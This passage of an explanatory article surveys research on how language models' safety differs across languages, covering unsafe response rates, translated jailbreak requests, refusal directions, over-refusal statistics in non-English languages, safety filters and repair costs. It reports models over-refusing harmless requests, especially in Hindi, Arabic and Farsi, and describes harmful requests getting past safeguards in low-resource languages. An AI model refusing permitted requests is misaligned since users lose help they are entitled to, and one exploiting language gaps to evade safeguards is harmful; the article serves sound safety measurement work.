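The developer of such an assistant could change the tokenizer, but not through ordinary fine-tuning. Developers of early Chinese versions of Llama merged a Chinese vocabulary into the original one. Newer methods take less work, but somebody still has to collect Telugu text, train the new embedding rows and check that the model hasn't got worse at anything else. Minixhofer and colleagues found that a network trained to supply rows for a base model also works, with some loss, for fine-tuned versions of it. One group could therefore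 train such a network for Llama 3 and share it with developers of Telugu, Bengali and Khmer assistants.

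## How much less safe models are outside English

Measuring a model's safety in another language takes more work than counting tokens, because researchers have to give the model harmful requests in that language and judge every answer. Researchers who did this in 2023 and 2024 found models much less safe in low-resource languages. In newer results, some models still give more harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese than in English, while others are least safe in English.

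### What the safety gap measures

The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. A language's safety gap is the difference between its rate and the English one:

gap(L) = unsafe response rate in L − unsafe response rate in English.

If a model answers 5% of requests harmfully in English and 8% in Thai, the gap for Thai is 3 percentage points. A negative gap would mean the model is safer in Thai. Some studies report ratios instead, which hide the scale of the problem. A Thai rate three times the English rate could mean 3% in Thai and 1% in English, or 30% and 10%.

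A measured gap can also have causes unrelated to safety training, such as the model not understanding the request. In a Telugu example from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a model asked about somebody's biological parents drifted into English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Such nonsense is harmless, so a study that counts it as safe makes the model look safer in Telugu than it is.

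Bad translation is another cause. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and about 11% had noticeable faults or worse. One Bengali version turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. Even a faithful translation may no longer describe anything harmful. One request that Vij and colleagues used to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

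The language model that usually grades answers in large studies can also make errors, and its accuracy may vary by language. In the tests that Vij and colleagues describe, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. The rate was no more than 5% in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese, so the judge was not simply worse in languages with less text. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

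Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the safety of seven recent models and tested five of them as judges of unsafe content. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a judge that flags every unsafe item and nothing else. On answers involving general harms, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 in English and between 0.75 and 0.77 in 16 other languages. On a second set, based on regulations from countries where people speak each language, it scored 0.76 in English but only 0.55 in Arabic and Hindi. Some of that drop may come from harder material, because each language's test covers different rules. Automated judges therefore seem about equally accurate across widely used languages on harms that every country recognises, but less reliable on local ones.

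### The early findings

The best-known early result comes from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They built a test, MultiJail, from 315 English requests in 18 categories of harm, each translated into nine other languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, requests in low-resource languages drew harmful answers about three times as often as those in high-resource ones. Other researchers found in 2023 that translated requests could get past the safeguards of GPT-4, an early model.

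Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models were less safe and worse at following instructions in lower-resource languages. Some of the harmful answers were therefore probably of little use to anyone trying to cause harm. But someone who asks about medicines or self-harm without bad intent can be hurt as easily by a muddled answer as by a competent one.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from the 50 studies they reviewed that a safety gap persists. However, the studies cover several generations of models, and the reviewers searched for terms such as "jailbreak" and "low-resource", which favour papers about failures. Their review is therefore good evidence that the gap has been common, but weaker evidence of its current size.

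### Ten languages and two open models

In January 2026, a network of government AI institutes published the test that Vij and colleagues describe. Singapore's institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

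The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, some by hand and some by machine, and native speakers checked them. Human annotators then decided whether each answer was acceptable, overruling the automated judge where they disagreed with it. This mattered because the disagreement between the judge and the annotators in Japanese was larger than most of the gaps between languages.

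The report labels the models A and B without saying which is which. Averaged across the languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Both models did slightly worse than in English in most other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of digital text. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result.

With 699 prompts per language, chance alone would rarely produce a difference above about five points, so the largest gaps are probably real. But they reflect relevance as well as safety, because an acceptable answer had to be both. Harmless nonsense could therefore lower a language's score. This matters most for Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, where the annotators saw more hallucination and gibberish.

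The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. The two models' average scores differed by 11 points, and their Swahili scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category of harm. A Swahili speaker could therefore have gained more by switching models than by switching to English.

The results also varied by type of harm. Models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these attempts only about half the time. Models did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, they did worse in English than in some other languages, about 8% below the best of them for Model A and 14% for Model B. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates this difference, since one of them was likely to do well by luck. In Cantonese,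 which the institutes tested only on privacy and intellectual property, the models failed in English but succeeded in Cantonese about as often as the reverse.

The test provides limited evidence because it used few annotators and, apart from some preliminary checks, only one run per language. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and at least one of the two models officially supported only English. Results from such a model are a poor guide to models whose developers promised to support Telugu.

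### Sixteen commercial models, 1.9 million answers

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University ran MultiJail on 16 newer commercial models from five families, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions. They varied the randomness of each model's word choice, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million answers.

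| Family | Unsafe response rate, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe response rate in English. GPT models followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the opposite pattern, with an unsafe response rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The Grok configurations that don't reason at length before answering had rates of 35.4% and 18.8%, respectively.

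Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 22 are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. Of the 16 models, six were least safe in English, and four of those six were versions of Grok. The researchers repeated the study on another set of requests, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. But eight of them were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern before, and eight Grok configurations no longer did. So a model that is least safe in English on one test may not be on another.

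A negative gap does not mean that Bengali speakers are well protected. Grok's gap is negative mainly because it does badly in English. Its 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language, is still higher than the average of any Claude, DeepSeek, GPT or Gemini configuration across all ten languages.

#### Separating the model, the request and the language

A raw unsafe response rate cannot show whether a failure comes from a weak model, a difficult request or a language. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students and the harmful requests are the questions. The probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

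P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ is the function from reward-model training that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the model is in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe this particular model is in language L than in English |
| β_i | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes every request, for every model |
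| τ_iL | Any further difficulty that this request has in this language |
| α_i | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

The three terms for language effects, δ, γ and τ, are zero in English. Suppose, with invented figures, that θ is 2, β is 0 and α is 1. The model then answers safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%, so its unsafe response rate is 12%. In a language with γ = 0.3 and δ = −0.2, the number inside σ falls to 1.5 and the unsafe response rate rises to 18%. If a particular request also has τ = 2 in that language, the number falls to −0.5 and the rate for that request rises to 62%. A language can therefore have a small general disadvantage but a much higher unsafe response rate on a few requests.

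The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ for that language by 1 would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore picked 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also kept the other values of τ small unless the data clearly supported larger ones. The resulting split between γ and τ is approximate. In a simulation resembling their data, where half the requests had language-specific problems, 27% of the 40 chosen requests had them. The main finding doesn't depend on the split, because the raw rates also show 22 configurations least safe in English.

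Language mattered much less than the model and the request. The researchers fitted their equation to nine languages and used it to predict the results in the tenth. It ranked a safe case above an unsafe one about 88% of the time. A prediction based only on the average rate for each language did so about 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

The language-specific problems were most common in the languages with the least text. After allowing for a language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests outside the chosen 40 were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, the same request also more often got a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A single run, as in the institutes' test, can miss this inconsistency.

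#### Were the refusals real?

Grok might look safer in Bengali and Javanese only because it understands them less well. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini flag answers that showed Grok had not understood the language, such as statements that it could not read the script, requests for a translation and off-topic replies. They then removed these answers, along with requests the provider had blocked, and recalculated the rates.

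| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe response rate before | Unsafe response rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Failures to understand the request were most common in Javanese, but they were far too rare to explain why English was the least safe. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that did worst in English. Typically, the model complied in detail in English and gave a short refusal in the low-resource language.

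The check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, even though a model could refuse after recognising one alarming word and understanding little else. Such a model would be safe on this test but would probably also refuse harmless requests containing that word.

The grading is less certain in some languages than in others. Two of the researchers marked 30 answers per language, with help from native speakers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and from Google Translate in the rest. Their agreement with the judge averaged 0.96 in English but 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese and 0.74 in Javanese, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Thirty answers are too few to measure this precisely. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the unsafe response rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Gaps of two or three points could therefore depend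 on the choice of judge, but Grok's gap is too large to be explained that way.

#### Which requests cause trouble

Zhang and colleagues report that the requests with the largest language-specific problems tend to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 worst combinations of request and language, the average τ was 4.02 for theft, 2.70 for weapons and 2.17 for discrimination.

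However, most of theft's lead comes from one request, about hot-wiring a car. It accounts for seven of the 15 highest values in the study, each in a different language. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination. "Hot-wire" is an English idiom that is hard to translate, and native speakers rated the Bengali version as poor. So there is little reason to think that safety training carries over especially badly for theft. The evidence is better for weapons, which have 16 of the worst 100 entries, but the averages cover only those extreme cases and don't measure how often models fail on weapons in general.

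Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, although poor translations are much more common among the extreme values. Cultural differences may explain some of the extreme values that poor translation doesn't. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with very high τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was for somebody's American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

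### What Anthropic reports about newer models

Anthropic publishes safety results in system cards, the reports it releases with new models. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives results for single requests in English only. By February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the company was testing in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 handled harmful requests about equally well in all seven languages, though the share of harmless answers was lowest in English.

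The same card also gives the rate of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that a model declines.

| Model | English | Russian | French | Chinese | Korean | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0.59% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 1.49% | 1.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.35% | 0.54% | 0.56% | 0.82% | 1.06% | 1.09% |

Opus 4.6 refused only about 1% of harmless requests in Hindi and Arabic, but that was almost three times its rate in English. Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution and helpfulness slightly differently in some languages. This disadvantage is easy to overlook because a model that refuses too much looks very safe when tested only on harmful requests.

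According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, differences between the seven languages were again minimal. By July, Anthropic was no longer reporting results for each language. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the same seven languages but gives only rates combined across them, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again gave a single rate for harmful requests in all seven languages.

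A combined rate still limits how high the rate in any one language can be. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the safety instructions it uses on its own website, Claude.ai, 0.47% of the answers were harmful. If each of the seven languages had the same number of requests and every failure came from one language, that language's rate would be 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%. Without those instructions, as when a business builds its own service on the model, the combined rate was 5.33%. The same calculation then allows a rate of up to 37% in one language. That limit is too loose to be useful, though nothing suggests that any language is near it.

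The combined figures are more informative for some harms. Opus 5 gave no harmful answers to single requests in Anthropic's child-safety tests, so there was no gap between the languages tested. Its over-refusal rate without the website's instructions was 0.09%, so under the same assumption the rate in any one language was at most 0.63%. Opus 4.6 had a higher rate than that in Hindi, so over-refusal in Hindi has probably fallen, unless changes to the test explain the difference.

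The seven languages include none of the low-resource languages in which the earlier studies found the largest gaps. Bengali, Swahili, Javanese, Telugu, Amharic and Yoruba are all missing. So are Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese, which have plenty of speakers and test material. Anthropic's harder tests covered even fewer languages. The 140,000 less obvious requests it generated for Opus 4.6, half harmful and half harmless, were all in English.

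### Where a gap remains

Among commercial models, the clearest remaining gap is in OpenAI's smaller GPT models, which are often less safe in Swahili and Javanese than in English. The two open models in the institutes' test also did somewhat worse in most languages than in English. Grok and DeepSeek do worse in English on MultiJail, although DeepSeek's unsafe response rate is so low that the difference hardly matters. Claude's results vary between versions. The strongest current models have no published results in low-resource languages.

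The evidence of a disadvantage is most consistent for Javanese and Swahili, where it appears in both the number of problem requests and the GPT results. Bengali doesn't fit a simple ranking by amount of text, since it was Grok's safest language but has some of the highest values of τ. Japanese and Mandarin had a gap in the institutes' test even though neither is short of text. So the amount of text in a language is only a rough guide to how safe a model will be in it.

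Among the harms researchers have compared, models are most clearly weaker outside English at resisting attempts to override their instructions. They show little or no consistent disadvantage on privacy and intellectual property. Harms specific to one place are much harder to assess because most tests start from English requests. Lemofouet and colleagues also found especially few safety tests for African languages. A model could pass a Hausa translation of MultiJail and still describe a toxic local product as safe, because MultiJail's requests were originally in English and are unlikely to mention that product.

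## Why safety training crosses languages only in part, and what repair costs

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in English often refuses them in French or Chinese too, even if its developer supplied few examples in those languages. Much less of this training carries over to languages that had little text in pretraining. Developers can improve the transfer in several ways, and most of the expense is paying people who speak the language.

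### How an English refusal reaches other languages

For a Spanish sentence and its English translation, a well-trained multilingual model produces similar internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes from a text. Safety training in English makes the model refuse when its state resembles those of the harmful requests in the training data, so it also tends to refuse Spanish versions of those requests.

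Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied this in 14 languages and several families of open models. They compared the internal states for harmful and harmless requests, and found that the difference between the two pointed in roughly the same direction in all the languages they examined closely. A request's position along this direction largely determines whether the model refuses. If r stands for the direction and h for the model's state, the refusal signal is

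s = r · h,

where the dot means the same multiplication as in the scoring of tokens. The higher s is, the more likely the model is to refuse.

The signal works less well outside English because the model separates harmful from harmless requests less cleanly there. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model refuses whenever s is above a threshold, and s follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5.

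| Language and threshold | Average s, harmful requests | Average s, harmless requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 | 8 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Bengali, 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 37% | 9% |
| Bengali, 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 16% | 25% |

In Bengali the model makes more mistakes of both kinds. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 prevents more than half of the harmful answers, but the model then refuses a quarter of harmless requests. To reduce both errors at once, training has to move the two averages further apart.

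Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and tested them on one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The separation score in the table is close to 1 when harmful and harmless requests form two tight, distant groups, and close to 0 when the groups overlap.

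| Language | Native speakers | Resource class (0 to 5) | Separation score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% |

The refusal direction in Belarusian was close to the English one, while in the other three languages it differed substantially. Belarusian probably benefits from its resemblance to Russian, which has far more text. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi, but it is written in Cyrillic, so the model may not be able to apply much of what it learned from Farsi text in Arabic script. The last column overstates the danger, because it counts every answer that isn't a refusal, including nonsense.

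Separation scores are also an imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse. Wang and colleagues measured a higher score for Yoruba than for German on Llama 3.1 8B (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. They attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a tight group that still lay too close to the harmless ones. Even recognising harm may not be enough to make a model refuse. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that when models answer harmful requests in languages with a moderate amount of text, their internal states often still distinguish those requests from harmless ones.

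### Strong transfer for toxicity, weak transfer for refusals

English training alone can greatly reduce toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to make the non-toxic one more likely. They then had each model continue prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the prompts. Afterwards it did so for 3.9%.

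Larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters but all of mGPT's. Llama 3 8B, for example, went from 64.2% to 20.1%. Every model also wrote somewhat less fluently after the training.

Li and colleagues identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons (small processing units) that contributed to toxic text. Some of them promoted offensive words in several languages at once. Safety training in English made these neurons less active in all 17 languages, which explains how it could reduce toxicity in Korean and Spanish without any examples in those languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. It generally fell most in the languages whose sentences the researchers could most accurately match to their English translations by comparing the model's internal states (a correlation of 0.73).

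Refusals transferred much less well in an experiment by Shen, Tan and colleagues (*The Language Barrier*, 2024). They translated a standard set of English safety data into other languages and trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on all of it. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. The table shows the unsafe response rate, excluding irrelevant answers.

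| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Demonstrations in all the languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own training for its chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Demonstrations lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages but by only about 10 in the low-resource ones, although both groups had training data. Training on a single low-resource language did not help even that language. Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck because it included too little text in these languages for later training to build on.

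That conclusion is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out others. Reinforcement learning left the model less safe than training on demonstrations alone, even in high-resource languages, so the training recipe was probably poor. A fairly small translation model produced the data, and bad translations into Kamba or Igbo could explain part of the weak result. The base model also gave irrelevant answers to about two thirds of the requests in high-resource languages and three quarters in low-resource ones, so the first row of the table is based on a minority of its answers.

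The toxicity and refusal results are compatible if safety training transfers better to languages the model already knows well. All 17 languages in the toxicity experiment had enough text for Google's automatic toxicity scorer to support them, but Kamba does not. The tasks also differ, because a model can avoid insults by suppressing certain words, but to refuse it has to recognise what an instruction is for and write a different kind of answer.

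Later work has mostly supported this account. Refusals transfer well among languages that a model handles competently, partly to Belarusian and poorly to Bashkir. But some newer commercial models are least safe in English, so transfer from English cannot be the only influence on how safe they are in other languages.

### Four explanations for weak transfer

A model that doesn't understand a request is likely to give an irrelevant answer rather than a competent harmful one. GPT-4 gave both kinds of answer in 2024. Shen and colleagues found that only about 80% of its answers in low-resource languages were relevant, compared with nearly 100% in high-resource ones. Complete incomprehension is rare in newer models. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found that GPT-4.1 mini failed to understand 0.32% of harmful requests in Javanese and none in the other nine languages they tested.

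Partial comprehension is a better explanation. In the government institutes' joint test, Vij and colleagues report 21 cases out of 496 in which a model answered acceptably in English but unacceptably in Farsi. Most of these Farsi answers were broadly safe but contained an unsafe detail. When asked in English about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, a model advised the user to avoid direct contact and report the neighbour, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour.

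A shortage of safety data in a given language seems to matter less than one might expect. Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested this in *CREST* with filters, which are separate programs that label text safe or unsafe. On Assamese tests, a filter trained only on Assamese data had an F1 score of 0.85, and one trained only on Hindi data scored 0.84. For Sindhi, the Hindi-trained filter was slightly better than one trained on Sindhi. But all the data and tests were translated from English, so the Assamese examples contained nothing specific to Assam for a filter to learn.

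Cultural differences explain other failures. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a safety test based on local norms, the larger version of CREST scored 0.57, compared with 0.86 on ordinary English tests. Native speakers told Zhang and colleagues that several requests seemed less threatening in their culture, which can happen even when the translation is perfect. But culture can't easily explain why a model refuses a request about a crime in English and answers the same request in Tajik.

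Token fragmentation is the least tested explanation. Icelandic scored 0.79 on Bansal and Mishra's smaller filter, while Galician scored 0.83. Bansal and Mishra attribute Icelandic's low score to complex word forms that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces. But Hausa also scored 0.79 and Thai 0.78, and the comparison doesn't include token counts. Isolating the effect of fragmentation would take a controlled comparison like the one Lotz and colleagues made for translation.

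The evidence therefore best supports the amount of pretraining text as the cause of the largest gaps. Culture probably accounts for many failures that more text translated from English would not fix.

### Translated safety data

Translation is the cheapest way to extend safety training, and quality can matter more than quantity. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Paul and colleagues (2025) found that 40,000 translated Hindi examples that passed automatic quality checks worked at least as well as 200,000 unchecked ones. They translated with a large language model because standard translation software corrupted code, formulas and web addresses.

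Translation can also remove the harm that the model is supposed to recognise. In the joint test, one request asked a model to "forge" somebody's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that only means "copy". If a developer used the Malay sentence in safety training, the model would learn to refuse a harmless request.

### Data from native speakers

Several projects combine automatic generation with work by native speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one, CultureGuard, in which a language model generated examples suited to each culture, a safety classifier screened them and native speakers checked the result. The dataset has 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, or about 43,000 per language. A filter trained on it did better on non-English tests than filters trained on translated English data, and it also worked in languages outside the nine.

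SEALGuard used 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some from local sources and the rest translated, to develop a filter for Southeast Asia. The filter blocked harmful requests 48% more successfully than Llama Guard, Meta's filter. Adding carelessly translated data made LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, worse.

Most of these datasets are still partly translated or machine-generated. Writing every example from scratch would cover local harms better, and Vij and colleagues recommend adapting test prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. But few languages have enough paid writers to produce 43,000 examples.

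### Training that aligns a language with English

Developers can also train a model to treat a request in one language as it treats the same request in English. One method covered by Lemofouet and colleagues, called Multi-Lingual Consistency, penalises the model when translations of the same request produce internal states that point in different directions. In simplified form, the penalty for language L could be

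1 − cos(h_English, h_L),

where the cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This method needs translated requests but no model answers in the other languages, which saves most of the writing. Another method, MPO, narrows the difference between languages in how strongly the model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones. It did better than standard preference training on multilingual safety tests, even with noisy data.

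Some methods require no training. Liang and colleagues (2026) calculated a correction for a small set of a model's weights, which made the model safer in low-resource languages with a negligible effect on reasoning. They tested it on eight languages and two model families.

All these methods are limited by the language they copy. xAI's Grok, for example, is less safe in English than in Bengali, so aligning its Bengali answers with its English ones could make the Bengali answers less safe. Copying English also can't teach a model about dangers that English data leaves out.

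### Separate filters

A filter checks requests, answers or both, and can block them without changing the model. CREST is a filter meant to cover many languages at once. Bansal and Mishra, who work at the AI security company Repello AI, built it from XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages. They translated a set of requests into all 100 and averaged XLM-R's internal states for each language. They then sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages and chose one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in total, including Hindi, Swahili and English. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained the filter on all 13 together.

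The larger of the two CREST filters has about 560 million parameters. Averaged over six tests, it scored 0.86 in English and 0.85 across 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13. Scores for these 11 ranged from 0.83 in Icelandic to 0.86 in Javanese. The choice of training languages made a moderate difference. On languages of the Indian group, a filter trained on Hindi scored 0.86, one trained on Chinese 0.83, and one trained on both 0.88.

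The high scores say little about wrongful blocking, because some of the tests contain only harmful requests. XSTest is more informative. Its harmless prompts sound dangerous on purpose, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. CREST scored 0.70 on it. In its original form, XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. If CREST's version had the same mix and the filter caught 90% of the harmful prompts, a score of 0.70 would mean that it also blocked 54% of the harmless ones:

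2 × 180 ÷ (2 × 180 + 20 + 135) = 0.70,

where 180 is the number of harmful prompts caught, 20 the number missed and 135 the number of harmless prompts blocked. A filter that blocked everything would score 0.62. Ordinary requests rarely look so suspicious, so the rate in everyday use would be far lower. But a nurse asking about overdoses could run into the problem often.

Even without a filter, a model can be too cautious in one language. In the joint test, one of the two models often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi. Adding a filter to such a model would block even more harmless requests, so tests need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

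Another option is to translate text into English before classifying it. Bell and colleagues (2025), whom Lemofouet and colleagues cite, found that this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. This approach needs no safety data in the original language, but it needs a translation system that preserves insults and threats, and it delays every message.

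### What one language costs

The joint test's workflow of translation, native review and human annotation makes it possible to estimate how much work it takes to add a language. The time needed to check translations varied widely. Machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin wording and simplified characters, so the native speaker had to rewrite much of the text. Some Telugu prompts had already been translated from Japanese into English, so any mistakes from that step carried over. Telugu also had only one annotator, so nobody else could catch that person's mistakes. Korean had four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds.

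The estimate below uses the number of prompts and models from the joint test. The rates, times and extra runs are assumptions. People earn $30 an hour, each prompt has 300 characters, machine translation costs $20 per million characters, and generating and automatically grading an answer costs 5 cents. Two annotators spend four minutes each on every answer from the first run. Nine more runs bring the total to ten, the number that Zhang and colleagues used, and one annotator checks a tenth of the extra answers.

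| Step | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation of 699 prompts | – | $4 |
| Native review, 5 minutes per prompt | 58 | $1,748 |
| First run of two models, 1,398 answers | – | $70 |
| Annotation of the first run | 186 | $5,592 |
| Nine more runs, 12,582 answers | – | $629 |
| Annotation of a tenth of these | 84 | $2,516 |
| Total | 328 | $10,559 |

Human work accounts for 93% of the total cost. If each prompt needed 15 minutes of correction, as might happen with Cantonese, the total would rise to about $14,000. At wages of $10 an hour, it would fall to about $4,000. The prompts need to be translated and reviewed only once, for about $1,750, but testing each additional model would cost another $4,400.

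This pays only for measuring the problem. Suppose a developer tries to repair it by translating 200,000 training examples of 1,500 characters each and keeping the best 40,000, as in the Hindi project. Translation would cost $6,000, and having native speakers check 2,000 of the examples would cost $5,000. With testing, the total for one language would be about $22,000, excluding engineers' salaries and computing. Checking all 40,000 examples would take 3,333 hours and raise the total to about $117,000. If native speakers had to write all 40,000 from scratch, at 15 minutes each, the total would be about $311,000.

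At the lowest of these figures, repairing 100 languages would cost $2.2 million, which a large AI company could afford. But that figure assumes good machine translation, which is available mainly for languages that already have plenty of text. The languages with the largest safety gaps are more likely to need the more expensive repair, and even with enough money it may be hard to find enough qualified people. If a model works poorly in a language, even good safety data may achieve little until the model has trained on more ordinary text in that language.

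### Hosted models and released weights

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once. If OpenAI improves refusals in Swahili or puts a better filter in front of a model, users get the change with their next request. The company can also collect failures from real conversations and test again. Protection can still depend on how people reach the model, because a filter that a company adds only to its own website does not protect people who use the same model through another business's app.

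Developers of open models publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. They can release a safer version later but can't change the copies people already have. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a school computer in Nigeria will keep its weak refusals in Yoruba until somebody replaces the model or adds a filter. The smaller CREST filter is free to download and has about 3.5% as many parameters as that model, so it would add little computing. But whoever runs the computer has to know the problem exists, choose a filter and check how many harmless questions it blocks.

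Lemofouet and colleagues report that training a model on a new language can weaken its existing refusals even when all the new text is harmless. A local team that adapts an open model to Hausa, for example, therefore has to test its safety again in both English and Hausa, and each such team has to pay for its own tests.

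## Does the disadvantage reinforce itself?

Developers can repair much of what English-centred tokenizers and safety data got wrong, but the repairs may not keep up if poor models in a language lead to still poorer ones. The history of ASCII is one reason to expect this. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ASCII left lasting costs for people who write in other scripts.
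2. English-centred tokenizers and safety data resemble ASCII in the respects that made those costs last.
3. Therefore they will leave lasting costs too.

### Testing the comparison with ASCII

The first premise is true, but the lasting disadvantages are mostly small: longer UTF-8 text, translated domain names and patchy support for email addresses in other scripts. So even if the second premise were true, it would follow only that some disadvantage will remain, not that it will be serious.

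The second premise is weaker. ASCII persisted because computers had to exchange text, and anyone who adopted a different code alone risked sending files that others could not read. Language models exchange text too, but they don't normally exchange tokens. When OpenAI doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary for GPT-4o, people still typed and read the same characters, and no other company had to agree. Safety data is even easier to change in this respect, because nobody outside the company needs to handle it.

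In another way, the comparison with Unicode is too optimistic. Unicode gave nearly all scripts their codes in one shared list, but safety training has no equivalent. Safety training transfers least well to the languages with the least text, so improving it for Hindi may do little for Hausa.

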